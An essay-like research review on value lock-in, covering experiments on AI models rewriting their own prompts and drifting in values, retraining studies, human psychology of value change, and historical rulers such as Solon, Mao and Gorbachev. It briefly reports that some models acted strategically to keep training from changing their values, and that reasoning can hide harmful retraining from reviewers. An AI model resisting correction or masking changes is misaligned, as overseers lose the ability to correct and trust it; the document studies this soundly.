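In some of the 54 runs, the instruction was to create a happier version of the model. One Grok-4 run replaced the model's name with "Lumen" in its first rewrite. GPT-4o changed more slowly. Its early prompts described it as an AI, but those references were all gone by the tenth version, and a late version read, "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". A trial that ended after one rewrite would have shown only Grok-4's change.

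Stroganov also used earlier prompts to review later ones, much as the ruler's saved model would review her. The test used a sample of rewrites from runs in which the models tried to improve themselves. For each rewrite, the model answered a question under the old prompt and again under the new one. Then, using the old prompt, it judged the two answers without knowing which was which.

GPT-5.1 had adopted every rewrite of its prompt as an improvement, but a judge using the old prompt preferred the old answer eight times and the new answer three times, and could not choose between them seven times. Review by an earlier version can therefore catch a decline that a system's own trials missed, although eighteen comparisons are few and the judge may miss the same problems as the model.

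For GPT-4o, all twenty comparisons were ties, even though about 30% of the distinct words in a typical new prompt were new. Each comparison was between one version and the next, so the ties don't show that the first version would have tied with the ninety-sixth.

### Whether AI models keep their values

A saved model will protect a ruler's values poorly if its own values change while it reasons or after engineers retrain it. Early tests looked at whether models had consistent preferences to begin with. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between cards in the game Dominion, then showed them any preferences that went in circles, like those of Omohundro's traveller. GPT-4 had fewer circular preferences and always chose to remove them, whereas GPT-3.5 sometimes kept them. The researchers called their results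 very preliminary, and we may learn little about moral commitments from preferences about cards.

In a later experiment by Stroganov, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the models' prompts, even in a GPT-4o run with more than a hundred rewrites. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the experiment measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The underlying models also never changed, so their original training may have kept restoring these values.

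*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studied models playing people with particular values in simulated conversations. With GPT-4o, only 1.9% of these characters drifted by a strict measure and 0.8% by a lenient one. But the models often failed to reproduce moderate values from the start, and they made many moderate characters too traditional. A saved model of a moderately devout ruler could be stricter than she was and veto reforms she would have approved. Comparing its answers with its earlier ones would not reveal the error, because the earlier answers would be too strict as well.

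Retraining can change a model much more. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. The models largely acquired these positions in the first stage of training after the base model, when they learned to imitate example answers. One Llama model became much more neutral on immigration within the first tenth of that stage.

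The next stage, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, usually changed the models' positions little, mainly because the two answers tended to express nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs that expressed different values, the same kind of training could change those positions. A model that keeps its values through routine retraining may therefore lose them once somebody picks different data, so whoever chooses the data for the ruler's saved model would have some power over her veto.

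A model's reasoning can hide such a change. Kaplan retrained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on good advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share grew, and so did readings of its internal state. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide about half as much of the change. Someone reviewing the ruler's saved model should therefore test it with reasoning on and off, though larger models may behave differently.

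Reasoning may also affect the verdict. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that models that wrote out their reasoning gave more weight to self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, and to conservation, which includes tradition and security. They also responded less to most social cues in the question. If the saved model had this bias, the ruler's reform might fail because the model had reasoned at length, not because of her earlier beliefs. Some of the models tested were as old as GPT-3.5, so newer ones may not share the bias.

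Some models have also acted strategically to prevent training from changing their values, according to earlier work that Kaplan reviews.

### Objections to lasting control

These results bear on the objection that an AI system's values may be as hard to separate from its reasoning as a person's are. Restarting the original mind avoids the problem for a while, but after a few centuries the original will have to learn so much before it can judge a case that the learning could change its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that copies with less knowledge could supervise those with more. If that failed, the institution could ban risky lines of thought, though it would then understand the world less well.

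They also suggest that weak AI systems could recognise arguments that cause drift and keep them from the others. Such a filter would make mistakes. Suppose the ruler's systems read a million documents a year, and a thousand of these contain an argument that could weaken their devotion. A filter that stops 99.9% of the dangerous documents lets one through each year. If it also blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it withholds about ten thousand of them, which might include one proving that the scripture against leaving is a forgery.

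Supervisors could watch for changes in a system's goals without reading the argument that caused them, then reset the system. That would help if the filter let through a dangerous document, but not if it blocked a proof of forgery, because nobody would know the proof existed. Anyone checking the filter's decisions would have to read what it blocked and might be changed by it.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that even immortal AI would make values last. He points out that firms, cities and nations can survive indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software also "consistently rots", even though it does not age. He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AI system's values would form a separate module that stayed fixed while everything else changed.

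The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends less on immortality than on restarting the original mind, which nations cannot do with their founders. Software usually rots because the machines and programs around it change, but a dominant institution could prevent those changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Their reply to Hanson is therefore strongest for a ruler who would give up growth and invention to keep her values.

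She could stagnate safely only if nobody could overtake her, and Hanson doubts that too. Immortality does not give anyone control over rivals, and he is sceptical that one AI system would quickly become more powerful than everyone else. MacAskill thinks a country could lock in values within its own borders without dominating the world, and that the lock-in could last if defence became much easier than attack. If attack stayed easy, a stagnant country would probably lose to neighbours that kept inventing. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that aliens could end a lock-in.

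Rulers would face another difficulty if careful moral inquiry led everyone to similar conclusions wherever they started, which *AGI and Lock-in* allows is possible. Open reflection would then lead a ruler to the same conclusions as her rivals, so she could hold unusual values fixed only by forbidding some of the inquiry.

Hanson also objects to using central power to protect reflection. MacAskill's book, *What We Owe the Future*, proposes a long period of safety in which humanity debates its values before fixing any of them. Hanson thinks a power strong enough to arrange this could fix the values itself, and that MacAskill underestimates this danger. The ruler's arrangements would carry the same danger, since the systems that protect her open debate from rebels could also shut it down on her orders, or on the orders of whoever controls them after her.

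## Experiments and surveys on people's wish to keep their values

Nobody has yet had to decide whether a saved copy of herself may overrule her later opinions, but psychologists and economists have studied similar, smaller choices. They have asked people whether they would take a drug that changed their character and how different they expect to be in ten years. They have also offered people ways to restrict what they can do later.

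### Whether people want to change what is central to them

*Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies that asked young, healthy people about drugs to enhance psychological traits. People were much more reluctant to improve traits they thought fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. A Mind Hacks blog post on the research, *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), lists nineteen traits in the order people ranked them, with reflexes as the least fundamental and empathy and kindness as the most.

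People's most common worry was that they would no longer be authentic. This differs from the worry in the argument for goal preservation. A ruler might refuse a pill that doubled her devotion, even though it would serve the faith very well, because the devotion would not feel like hers.

The reluctance went away when advertising slogans presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it. People became more interested in the drug and no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits over more fundamental ones. An adviser who told a ruler that she had always been merciful at heart might therefore persuade her to accept a change she would have refused if it were described differently.

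Many people want to change their personalities, but they seem less interested in moral change. Reynolds (2020), in an article for the British Psychological Society, mentions a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of five broad traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people how much they wanted to change each of their traits, and asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted the 800 to change. Both groups wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after Sun and Goodwin adjusted for how much of each trait a person already had, so it cannot be explained only by people thinking they are already honest enough but too anxious.

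If rulers are similar, fewer of them will have goals like that of Bostrom's agent who wants to become compassionate, so fewer will have that kind of reason to let their values change. But people with only a weak wish to change don't necessarily want to stay the same. Someone who would rather become less anxious than more honest may have no objection to becoming more honest. A ruler like her would not ask for a debate about the faith but might not refuse one.

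People can also name moral improvements when asked. Sun, Wilt, Meindl and colleagues (2023) had 1,818 participants describe one change that would make them more moral. Because the study asked for a change, it doesn't show how many participants would have brought one up themselves.

### Moral change and being the same person

People may be reluctant to change their moral traits because they think they would become someone else, as Parfit's Russian thought he would if he lost his ideals. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) ran five studies of how people judge whether someone is still the same person after a change. In one, 148 Americans each read one version of a story about Jim, who receives part of a new brain after a car accident. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. The average rating was 2.3 when his mind was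 unharmed, 3.7 when he had lost the memories of his own life, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

In another study, 209 Americans imagined pills that permanently remove a single trait. They rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different). Moral traits averaged 60.7%, other personality traits 51.8% and memories 39.2%. Some of the individual ratings are more surprising:

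| Trait the pill removes | Average rated change |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 73.6% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53.4% |
| Religious piety | 52.1% |
| Wanting to be a doctor | 35.5% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20.4% |

Participants thought that curing a psychopath changed him more than removing a kind person's empathy changed her. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of later research, also reports that moral change, for better or worse, disrupts identity more than memory loss does. So a ruler who judges changes to her values by whether she would still be herself could fear correction as much as drift.

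Piety had the lowest rating of the twelve moral traits. But when 79 people were asked by Strohminger and Nichols about an old friend they had not seen for forty years, they rated becoming spiritual as a 64% change, more than becoming honest or generous. These samples came from the general public, and a ruler who had founded a state on her faith would probably rate losing that faith much higher.

All these answers are about other people. A man may also believe that he would be a different person without his temper and still want to lose it. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe earlier experiments in which people thought that another person's "true self" was morally good. Strohminger and Nichols add that people rely on their own moral beliefs when deciding whether a moral change reflects someone's true self. The ruler could therefore welcome a change she already partly approves of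 as a return to her true self and reject any other as a loss of it. Her test would then favour her current commitments, even if she had formally chosen open reflection.

### How much people expect to change

A person who wants to keep her values has little reason to protect them unless she thinks she might lose them. Suppose a ruler would lose 60 points, by her present standards, if her values drifted. A guard would prevent this, but it would also delay useful reforms, which would lose her 3 points. The guard is worth having if she puts the chance of drift above 5%. If she puts it at 2% when it is really 20%, she will turn down a guard that would prevent an average loss of 12 points.

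Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people make this kind of mistake throughout adult life. For their study of values, they recruited 2,717 people aged 18 to 68, about 82% of them women, through the website of a French television show about happiness. Everyone rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

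The researchers compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. People expected less change than the older group remembered, with a regression coefficient of −0.46. The gap narrowed with age, but the coefficient was still −0.34 for people over fifty, when many rulers hold power.

The psychologist Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the evidence came from memories rather than measurements of change. People who like to think they have grown may exaggerate how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection and asked another 7,130 people about things they were likely to remember correctly, such as the name of their best friend ten years before. Here too, people expected fewer changes than older people reported.

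They also used a panel study, the Midlife in the United States survey, which had tested the personalities of 3,808 adults in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. On a scale where 1 means an exact match, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. In the French sample, the agreement between people's present personalities and the ones they remembered was 0.51, but it was 0.65 for the ones they predicted. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change and to predict too little.

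This comparison is weaker than it looks because people's answers vary a little from day to day. The Americans answered on two occasions about nine years apart, but the French participants gave both sets of answers in one sitting. Suppose that when people took the American test twice in one week, the agreement between their two sets of answers was only 0.80. If the true agreement over nine years was 0.65, the measured agreement would be 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, and the French predictions would have been accurate.

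According to the science writer David Berreby, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, that people can expect to change without being able to say how. If each of a man's five favourite things has an independent 30% chance of changing, his best guess for each is that it will stay the same, although there is an 83% chance that at least one will change. The values study has a similar weakness. A woman who thinks her regard for tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by two points will give her present rating as her best guess, and the researchers will record her as expecting no change.

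Quoidbach and colleagues avoided this problem in one follow-up, which asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change. The younger people again predicted less change than the older ones remembered. But this study relied on memory and did not ask specifically about values, so the evidence that people underestimate changes in their values is suggestive at best. The American survey can't settle the question either, since it measured personality, and values may be more or less stable than personality.

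If the illusion is real, it affects the ruler in two opposite ways. She will be readier to hold the private debate, because she does not expect it to change what she wants. But she may also commit too much to her present values. In a further study of 170 people, some named their current favourite band and said they would pay an average of $129 to see it in ten years' time. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and would pay an average of only $80 to see it that week, though some of those bands may have got worse, which could explain part of the difference. A ruler who made this mistake might build the rule against leaving the faith into machines designed to last for centuries, simply because she assumed she would always want it, and not to guard against changing her mind.

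### Expecting others to come round

How willing the ruler is to allow debate will also depend on who she thinks would win it. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) found that people tend to expect others to adopt their views. They asked 254 Americans about nine topics, including abortion, climate change and basketball. Depending on the topic, between 64% and 91% thought their view would become more popular, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

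In a second study, 602 people estimated support for Donald Trump among those taking the survey. His supporters put it at 49% and expected 57% a year later, while his opponents put it at 37% and expected 29%. Each group expected opinion to move toward its own view. Both could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts, so they probably believed what they predicted. A survey of 824 people in four countries found the same tendency in China, Japan and Britain, but it was not statistically significant in the Netherlands.

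The belief was stronger when people thought of their view as a matter of fact. Rogers and colleagues asked some participants to explain why a sensible person might share their preference for Apple or Android phones, and others why a sensible person might prefer the alternative. Among the 277 people analyzed, 85% of those who had defended their own choice expected it to become the more popular one, compared with 70% of the rest. A ruler who thinks of her faith as plainly true is therefore likely to be especially confident that open debate would confirm it. Given this evidence, it also seems realistic that each of the three factions in the earlier example gave itself a 60% chance of winning the argument.

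Despite these averages, some people expect opinion to move away from their views. Among the Americans who wanted abortion to be harder to obtain, 47% predicted that opinion would move the other way. A ruler who expected this because she had watched neighbouring countries abandon her faith one after another would have much more reason to forbid debate than one who expected the world to adopt her views.

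Confidence may also make people less active in defending what they care about. Rogers and colleagues worked with the Democratic Governors Association on a fundraising e-mail to 660,542 addresses. Half the recipients read that the Democratic candidate in Florida was narrowly ahead, and the other half read that he was narrowly behind. The first version brought in 145 donations and the second 196. The difference was only about 15 donors per 100,000 recipients, and an appeal from a losing campaign may be more urgent. Still, the result fits the idea that a ruler who expected her successors to share her faith would do less to bind them to it.

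### Who accepts a restriction on herself

Some people foresee that they will act against their present plans and accept restrictions to prevent it. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, studied this with a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 clients a savings account that they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only attraction. Of these clients, 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among the clients offered the account than in a control group.

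Beforehand, the researchers had asked clients whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, and then whether they would rather have 200 pesos in six months or the larger sum in seven. Some people were impatient about the near choice but patient about the distant one. Such people plan to save later, but spend the money when the time comes. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, though this was significant only at the 10% level. For men the difference was 4.6 points and could easily have been chance.

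The account protected clients from temptation, not from value drift. A mother who spends the school fees on a party in March usually still wants her daughter to go to school. If the ruler lost her faith, she would no longer want what her guard protected, and she would try harder to get round it. The contract had something like a guard, since it let clients withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but not because they had changed their minds about what was worth saving for.

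Later research casts doubt on whether people accept such offers because they understand their own weaknesses. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, a study with 1,248 participants, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts that penalised them for missing a target for gym visits and gave no reward for meeting it. About half of those who signed up to go more often also signed up to go less often, though hardly anyone can have needed both. Signing up had little to do with how inconsistent people were, and some of the demand came from errors in judging what the contracts were worth. In *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, Suchy and Toussaert (2024) proposed to look for similar mistakes on a food-ordering platform by asking people to state their preferences among the same meals twice, using three different methods.

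If people accept restrictions partly by mistake, a ruler's founding decree forbidding her ever to revise the faith is weaker evidence that she feared her values would drift. She might have signed a decree requiring yearly revision just as readily if a minister had given her that one instead.

People who do foresee the problem can still choose a safeguard that is too weak. In the field experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for breaking it. Of these, 55% broke the plan and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalty too low. Those who seemed to understand their self-control problems best were less likely to sign up, and they chose larger penalties when they did. Similarly, a ruler who could remove her safeguard with only a little embarrassment would get almost no protection from it while still bearing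 its drawbacks.

A mild restriction can work if it suits the person. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* by offering people appointments for HIV tests. They found that ordinary appointments were an effective substitute for stricter commitments and increased demand for the tests, particularly among people with self-control problems. The ruler could similarly arrange to see a devout old friend every month and tell him what she now believes. He would have no veto, but she might find it awkward to tell him that she had stopped caring.

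### From bank clients to rulers

These studies sampled American internet users, French television viewers and clients of a Philippine bank. None recruited heads of government or chose participants because they held power. Rulers may differ from these people in relevant ways. For example, *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of mild psychopathic traits give less extra weight to morality when they judge identity, and some give it no extra weight. Strohminger and Nichols's averages are therefore a poor guide to any rulers who have such traits.

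The stakes were also low. Strohminger and Nichols's participants knew that no pill would arrive, and a person gives up nothing by saying she would refuse a kindness pill. The Trump forecasters could earn only about a dollar for accuracy. The Philippine savers risked real money, but most chose the date they would get it back. Nobody in these experiments permanently gave up the power to revise a value.

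A ruler would also have better information. People may neglect to guard their values because they can't imagine how they will change, but a capable adviser could tell the ruler that nine out of ten simulations of her had given up the rule. It is unclear whether she would then accept more restrictions. Carrera and colleagues found that telling people about their inconsistency made them less interested in commitment contracts. But those contracts were poor value for many who signed them, so the participants may only have been learning to refuse a bad offer.

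The participants chose for themselves, whereas the ruler's subjects would have to live with her choice. She might feel that she had no right to gamble with their salvation, or no right to settle the question for them. The experiments tested neither feeling, and none offered a choice between freezing a value, guarding it and leaving it open.

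## Cases of rulers who guarded against a change of values

For ten years, the Athenian lawgiver Solon gave up the power to revise his decisions. Early in the sixth century BC, the Athenians asked him to write new laws. According to Herodotus, in *Histories* (translated 1920), they swore oaths to keep for ten years whatever laws he made. Only Solon could then repeal a law, and he went abroad for those ten years so that nobody could compel him to do so.

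Before we count a story like this as evidence, we need to know whether the ruler said he feared a change of values, in himself or in his successors, and how he tried to prevent it. We also need to ask if the wish to keep power, one of the three motives that can produce the same order, would explain his conduct equally well.

### Solon's ten years abroad

The wish to keep power does not explain Solon's conduct well. The poor had hoped he would redistribute all property, and the upper class had hoped he would restore what they had lost when he cancelled debts. Aristotle writes in *The Athenian Constitution* that Solon could have made himself a despot by joining either side, but he disappointed both and left Athens.

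But he doesn't seem to have feared that his own values would change. In Aristotle's account, people kept criticising his laws and asking him about them, and he wanted neither to alter the laws nor to stay and be hated. If he had given in, he would have done so under pressure, still thinking his laws were right. His journey is therefore more like the Philippine savers' locked accounts than the Russian nobleman's document.

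Plutarch adds in his *Solon* that Solon meant the laws to last a hundred years and hoped the Athenians would get used to them while he was away. If so, Solon was counting on their values to change in his favour.

The evidence is also late, since Herodotus wrote more than a century after Solon. In *The Athenians' Oaths to Use "Whatever Laws Solon Should Make"*, the classicist Elisabetta Poddighe asks whether to believe him about the oaths at all. Later events are less doubtful. The old factions were quarrelling again within four years, according to EncycloReader, and Solon's relative Peisistratus eventually took power by force. Ancient writers say that he left most of Solon's laws in place, so most of them outlasted the free government they belonged to.

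### Mao's fear for the third generation

Mao Zedong spoke about the values of his successors far more openly than Solon did. In the 1950s, the American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he hoped communist countries would change peacefully from within, through their third and fourth generations. Chinese leaders called this strategy "peaceful evolution". Bo Yibo, a former finance minister, described Mao's reaction in *Memoirs, Chinese Finance Minister Bo Yibo, Excerpt on Preventing 'Peaceful Evolution'* (1991).

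Mao told officials that they had to read Dulles's speeches word by word, with an English dictionary. In November 1959, he gave three of the speeches to a small group of leaders in Hangzhou, after his secretary had put a hostile commentary at the front of each. He evidently didn't expect Dulles to convert him, but he took precautions when he showed the speeches to his colleagues.

Mao worried about the people who would come after him. According to Bo, he said in August 1962 that officials needed regular training, because without it he might spend his whole life on revolution and end up producing capitalism and revisionism. "Revisionism" meant giving up the revolution while still claiming to be communist, which Mao thought the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had done.

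*Refutation of the So-Called Party of the Entire People* (Mao, 1964) gives the fullest statement of the remedy. It is part of a polemic against Khrushchev that the Party issued in the name of two editorial boards. It describes training successors as fundamentally important for as long as ten thousand years, and predicts that the struggle between socialism and capitalism will take one to several centuries.

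Many of its measures are meant to keep the people in charge from living in comfort. Officials must do manual labour, army officers must regularly serve as common soldiers, and nobody may draw a very high salary. The young Russian nobleman also expected comfort to corrupt him, but he tried to limit what his later self could do, whereas Mao tried to prevent the corruption.

Mao also wanted successors who would listen to the masses, work with people who disagreed with them and admit their mistakes, but they first had to be "genuine Marxist-Leninists". The polemic also quotes Lenin's warning that a party cannot allow "any argument with those who may bury it". Successors could therefore correct errors in how the Party pursued communism, but not question whether to pursue it.

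The wish to keep power explains much of this. In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised Mao's economic programme, the Great Leap Forward, which was already contributing to a catastrophic famine. Bo writes that Mao "erroneously believed" this was part of a combined attack by enemies inside and outside the Party. The next year, Mao told a Danish communist that Peng and seven others on the 192-member Central Committee were revisionists. He was now applying the term to a man who had correctly told him that his policy was failing. In the Cultural Revolution, which he launched in 1966, Mao used the same charge to destroy Liu Shaoqi, his expected successor.

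Still, if Mao had wanted only to keep his office, he would have had little reason to care about the third generation. Talk of future centuries could help justify a purge, but the salary rules and the years of training suggest that he also cared what happened after his death. The case is good evidence that a ruler can fear value drift in his successors, but it is no evidence that Mao feared it in himself.

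Mao's safeguards failed soon after his death in September 1976. Within a month, his successors had arrested his closest allies. By the end of 1978, Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice removed from office, was leading the Party towards markets. In 1981, the Party formally blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution, although it judged that his contributions far outweighed his mistakes.

### The Party's lessons from the Soviet collapse

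The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 gave the Chinese Communist Party another reason to worry about belief, though the Party's explanation of the collapse has changed. *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (The Diplomat, 2022) describes an earlier study that gave more weight to structural faults in the Soviet system and a later one that focused on betrayal by its last leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The article attributes the shift mainly to tighter social control in China after 2008, when protests were increasing. If that is right, the Party's need for stability shaped the lesson it drew from the collapse.

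Xi Jinping gave a similar explanation soon after he became Party leader in 2012. He told officials in Guangdong that an important reason for the Soviet collapse was the wavering of Soviet communists' ideals and convictions. In a speech the following January, he spoke of faith, devotion and sacrifice. The Party published a long version only in 2019, and Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019) warns that outsiders don't know how the text had changed since he delivered it.

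The Party's safeguards mainly target its own members and what people may say about its past. The Moscow Times' *Film About Soviet Collapse Used to Enforce Party Discipline in China* (2013) reports that officials had to watch a six-part documentary about the Soviet collapse, which the Party showed at dozens of political meetings. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse* reports that Xi also blamed the collapse on "historical nihilism", the Party's term for attacks on its official history, and that a 2018 law forbids defaming revolutionary heroes and martyrs. In *The Symptoms, Damages, and Lessons of Historical Nihilism*, Hu Zhongyue, a scholar of Marxism, defends such limits by arguing that the Soviet party undermined its own legitimacy when it let people reassess Lenin and Stalin.

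In these arguments, belief is largely a means of survival, so a leader who cared only about power could accept them all. Bitter Winter, a magazine critical of the Party, quotes Xi warning that China could suffer a Soviet-style tragedy if the young officials the Party trains don't believe in Marxism. According to ChinaTalk's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse*, his speeches also present the right worldview as what makes members willing to struggle and sacrifice for the Party. In *苏联亡党亡国的根本原因、教训与启示*, a paper on the causes and lessons of the Soviet collapse, Li Shenming, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, recommends both ideological work and absolute control of the army.

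The Party's record also suggests this, because it has accepted reforms that strengthened its rule at the expense of its doctrine. It allowed private business because this made the country richer, and in the early 2000s it opened its membership to private entrepreneurs, who would have been "new bourgeois elements" by the standards of the 1964 polemic. Some leaders may sincerely believe that markets serve socialism in the long run. But the Party has protected its monopoly on power much more consistently than it has protected Mao's idea of communism.

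Chinese writers disagree about why the Soviet party lost power. Some think it lost its faith, but in an essay that CSIS translated, the lesson is that the party lost touch with the people. A ruler who accepted that second explanation would want to hear more criticism.

### Three rulers who allowed more debate

When Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, he wanted to rescue socialism. He expected glasnost, or openness in public discussion, to expose bad officials and win support for reform, and in his book *Perestroika* (1987) he wrote that he was looking for answers within socialism. Newspapers then published accounts of Stalin's crimes, several republics demanded independence, and in 1990 Gorbachev agreed to end the Party's legal monopoly on power. By the end of 1991, he had lost office and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

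The political scientist Archie Brown argues in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) that Gorbachev began as a reformer of the Soviet system and ended close to a Western European social democrat. Gorbachev later stood by most of what he had done, but that does not show whether he would have considered the change in his views a correction when he took office in 1985.

Self-interest explains part of Gorbachev's conduct. Party officials had removed Khrushchev in 1964, and an elected legislature and a new presidency gave Gorbachev a position that did not depend on them. But self-interest does not explain why he chose not to use the army to hold Eastern Europe in 1989. He is probably the clearest case of a powerful ruler who let debate challenge his own commitments, though he had expected the debate to stop much sooner.

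Chiang Ching-kuo, the president of Taiwan from 1978 to 1988, had more control over the limits of debate. His party, the Kuomintang, had ruled under martial law since 1949. When opponents founded an illegal party in September 1986, he did not arrest them, and he lifted martial law the following July. However, he expected new parties to respect the constitution, reject communism and not advocate independence for Taiwan. He allowed debate over who should govern while trying to protect those commitments from challenge.

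Chiang was ill and had no serious rival, so he did not need the reform to keep his office. He may have wanted to keep his party in power. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *The Strength to Concede* (2013) that strong ruling parties in Asia have sometimes allowed democracy because they expected to win elections. The Kuomintang won the first direct presidential election in 1996, then lost in 2000 to a candidate from the party Chiang had declined to suppress. By then, Taiwanese politicians could openly argue for independence. The United States had also pressed for reform, and the murder of a Taiwanese-American writer by men working for Taiwan's military intelligence had embarrassed the government. Chiang's decision may therefore show little about how he would have acted without outside pressure.

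Pope John XXIII faced less outside pressure. He announced the Second Vatican Council in January 1959, three months after his election, when few people expected a council. At its opening in October 1962, he told the bishops that the substance of Christian doctrine was distinct from the way it was presented. He wanted the council to guard the substance while renewing the presentation, and he disagreed with advisers who saw only decline in the modern world.

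He then let the bishops go further than his officials wanted. In November 1962, most of the bishops voted to stop discussing an official draft on the sources of revelation, but they fell short of the two-thirds majority the rules required. John sent the draft back for rewriting anyway. He died the next June, and the council continued under Paul VI. In 1965, it declared that nobody should be forced to act against their beliefs in religious matters, which is very hard to reconcile with several nineteenth-century papal condemnations of religious freedom. If the ruler in the opening example had been a bishop there, she would have seen the council reject her founding commitment.

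The Catholic Church's inquiry into contraception shows how a ruler can allow reflection and still protect earlier commitments. John XXIII set up a commission to study the question, and Paul VI enlarged it and kept the subject out of the hands of the Second Vatican Council. Most of the commission's members concluded that the Church could change its teaching, but Paul refused in 1968. One reason he gave in the encyclical *Humanae Vitae* was that some of the proposed approaches departed from what the Church had constantly taught, a test that favoured existing teaching.

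Paul may also have feared that admitting such an error would weaken the Church's authority, so a wish to keep power may have played some part. But his own position was secure whichever way he decided. He was probably confident that the traditional teaching was true, which would explain his refusal equally well.

### Iran's unalterable principles

Iran's constitution contains a similar test. Its last article bars changes to the Islamic character of the political system, the Islamic basis of its laws, the official religion and the authority of the religious Leader. The translation in Iran Chamber Society's *Article 177* also lists the democratic character of the government and the use of referendums. Any other revision needs the Leader's approval and then a majority in a national vote.

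A separate body, the Guardian Council, reviews ordinary laws. Parliament can debate almost anything, but the council decides which bills take effect. According to UN Women's *Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran 1979, as amended to 1989*, the council checks every bill against Islam and the constitution within ten days, and three-quarters of its members must agree on any interpretation of the constitution. The Leader appoints the half of the council that judges whether a bill is Islamic.

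The founders clearly wanted their successors to keep the Islamic principles. But the protected list includes the Leader's authority, so a Leader who cared only about power would have approved of it too. He would have had less reason to protect referendums, though he might have thought them harmless while he controlled what reached the ballot.

Article 177 appears to date from the revision of July 1989, since *Constitution of Iran* gives the original 1979 document 175 articles and says the revision added two. The same revision relaxed the religious qualifications for the Leader. The founder, Ayatollah Khomeini, had died that June, and his successor, Ali Khamenei, did not hold the clerical rank that the original text required. Those in charge therefore made the principles unalterable at the same time as they adapted one of them to keep the system going.

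Khomeini had taken a similar position in January 1988, when he declared that Islamic government was among the primary rules of the faith and took priority even over prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage. He could sincerely have believed that no other duty was safe without an Islamic state. But once preserving the state outranks the other duties, an outsider can rarely tell from the ruler's decisions whether he values the faith or his power more.

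### How long entrenched clauses last

Iran is far from unusual in putting some principles beyond amendment. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined such limits across many countries in *Unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (2014). In later work, he counted the national constitutions since 1789 that include or once included an unamendable clause:

| Years of adoption | Constitutions | With an unamendable clause | Share |
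|---|---|---|---|
| 1789–1944 | 306 | 52 | 17% |
| 1945–1988 | 286 | 78 | 27% |
| 1989–2013 | 150 | 82 | 55% |

The rise in these clauses shows that constitution-makers increasingly want to bind later governments, but it is weaker evidence of their reasons. Some clauses protect a religion, and others protect elections or human rights. West Germany's founders made the protections for human dignity and democracy unamendable in 1949 because they had seen a dictator dismantle the previous constitution. Drafters may also copy neighbouring countries, or include a clause as part of a deal between factions. Nearly all of these motives concern what other people might do later. Drafters seldom hold power long enough for a clause to constrain them if they change their own minds.

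Roznai points out that most of these clauses don't forbid their own amendment, so in practice a government can first amend the clause and then change the principle it protected. Nothing in the translated text of Article 177 makes that article itself unalterable.

Portugal's revolutionary constitution of 1976 aimed at a classless society and put collective ownership of the main means of production on a list of principles that no revision was allowed to change. In 1989, parliament peacefully revised the list itself and cleared the way for large-scale privatisation.

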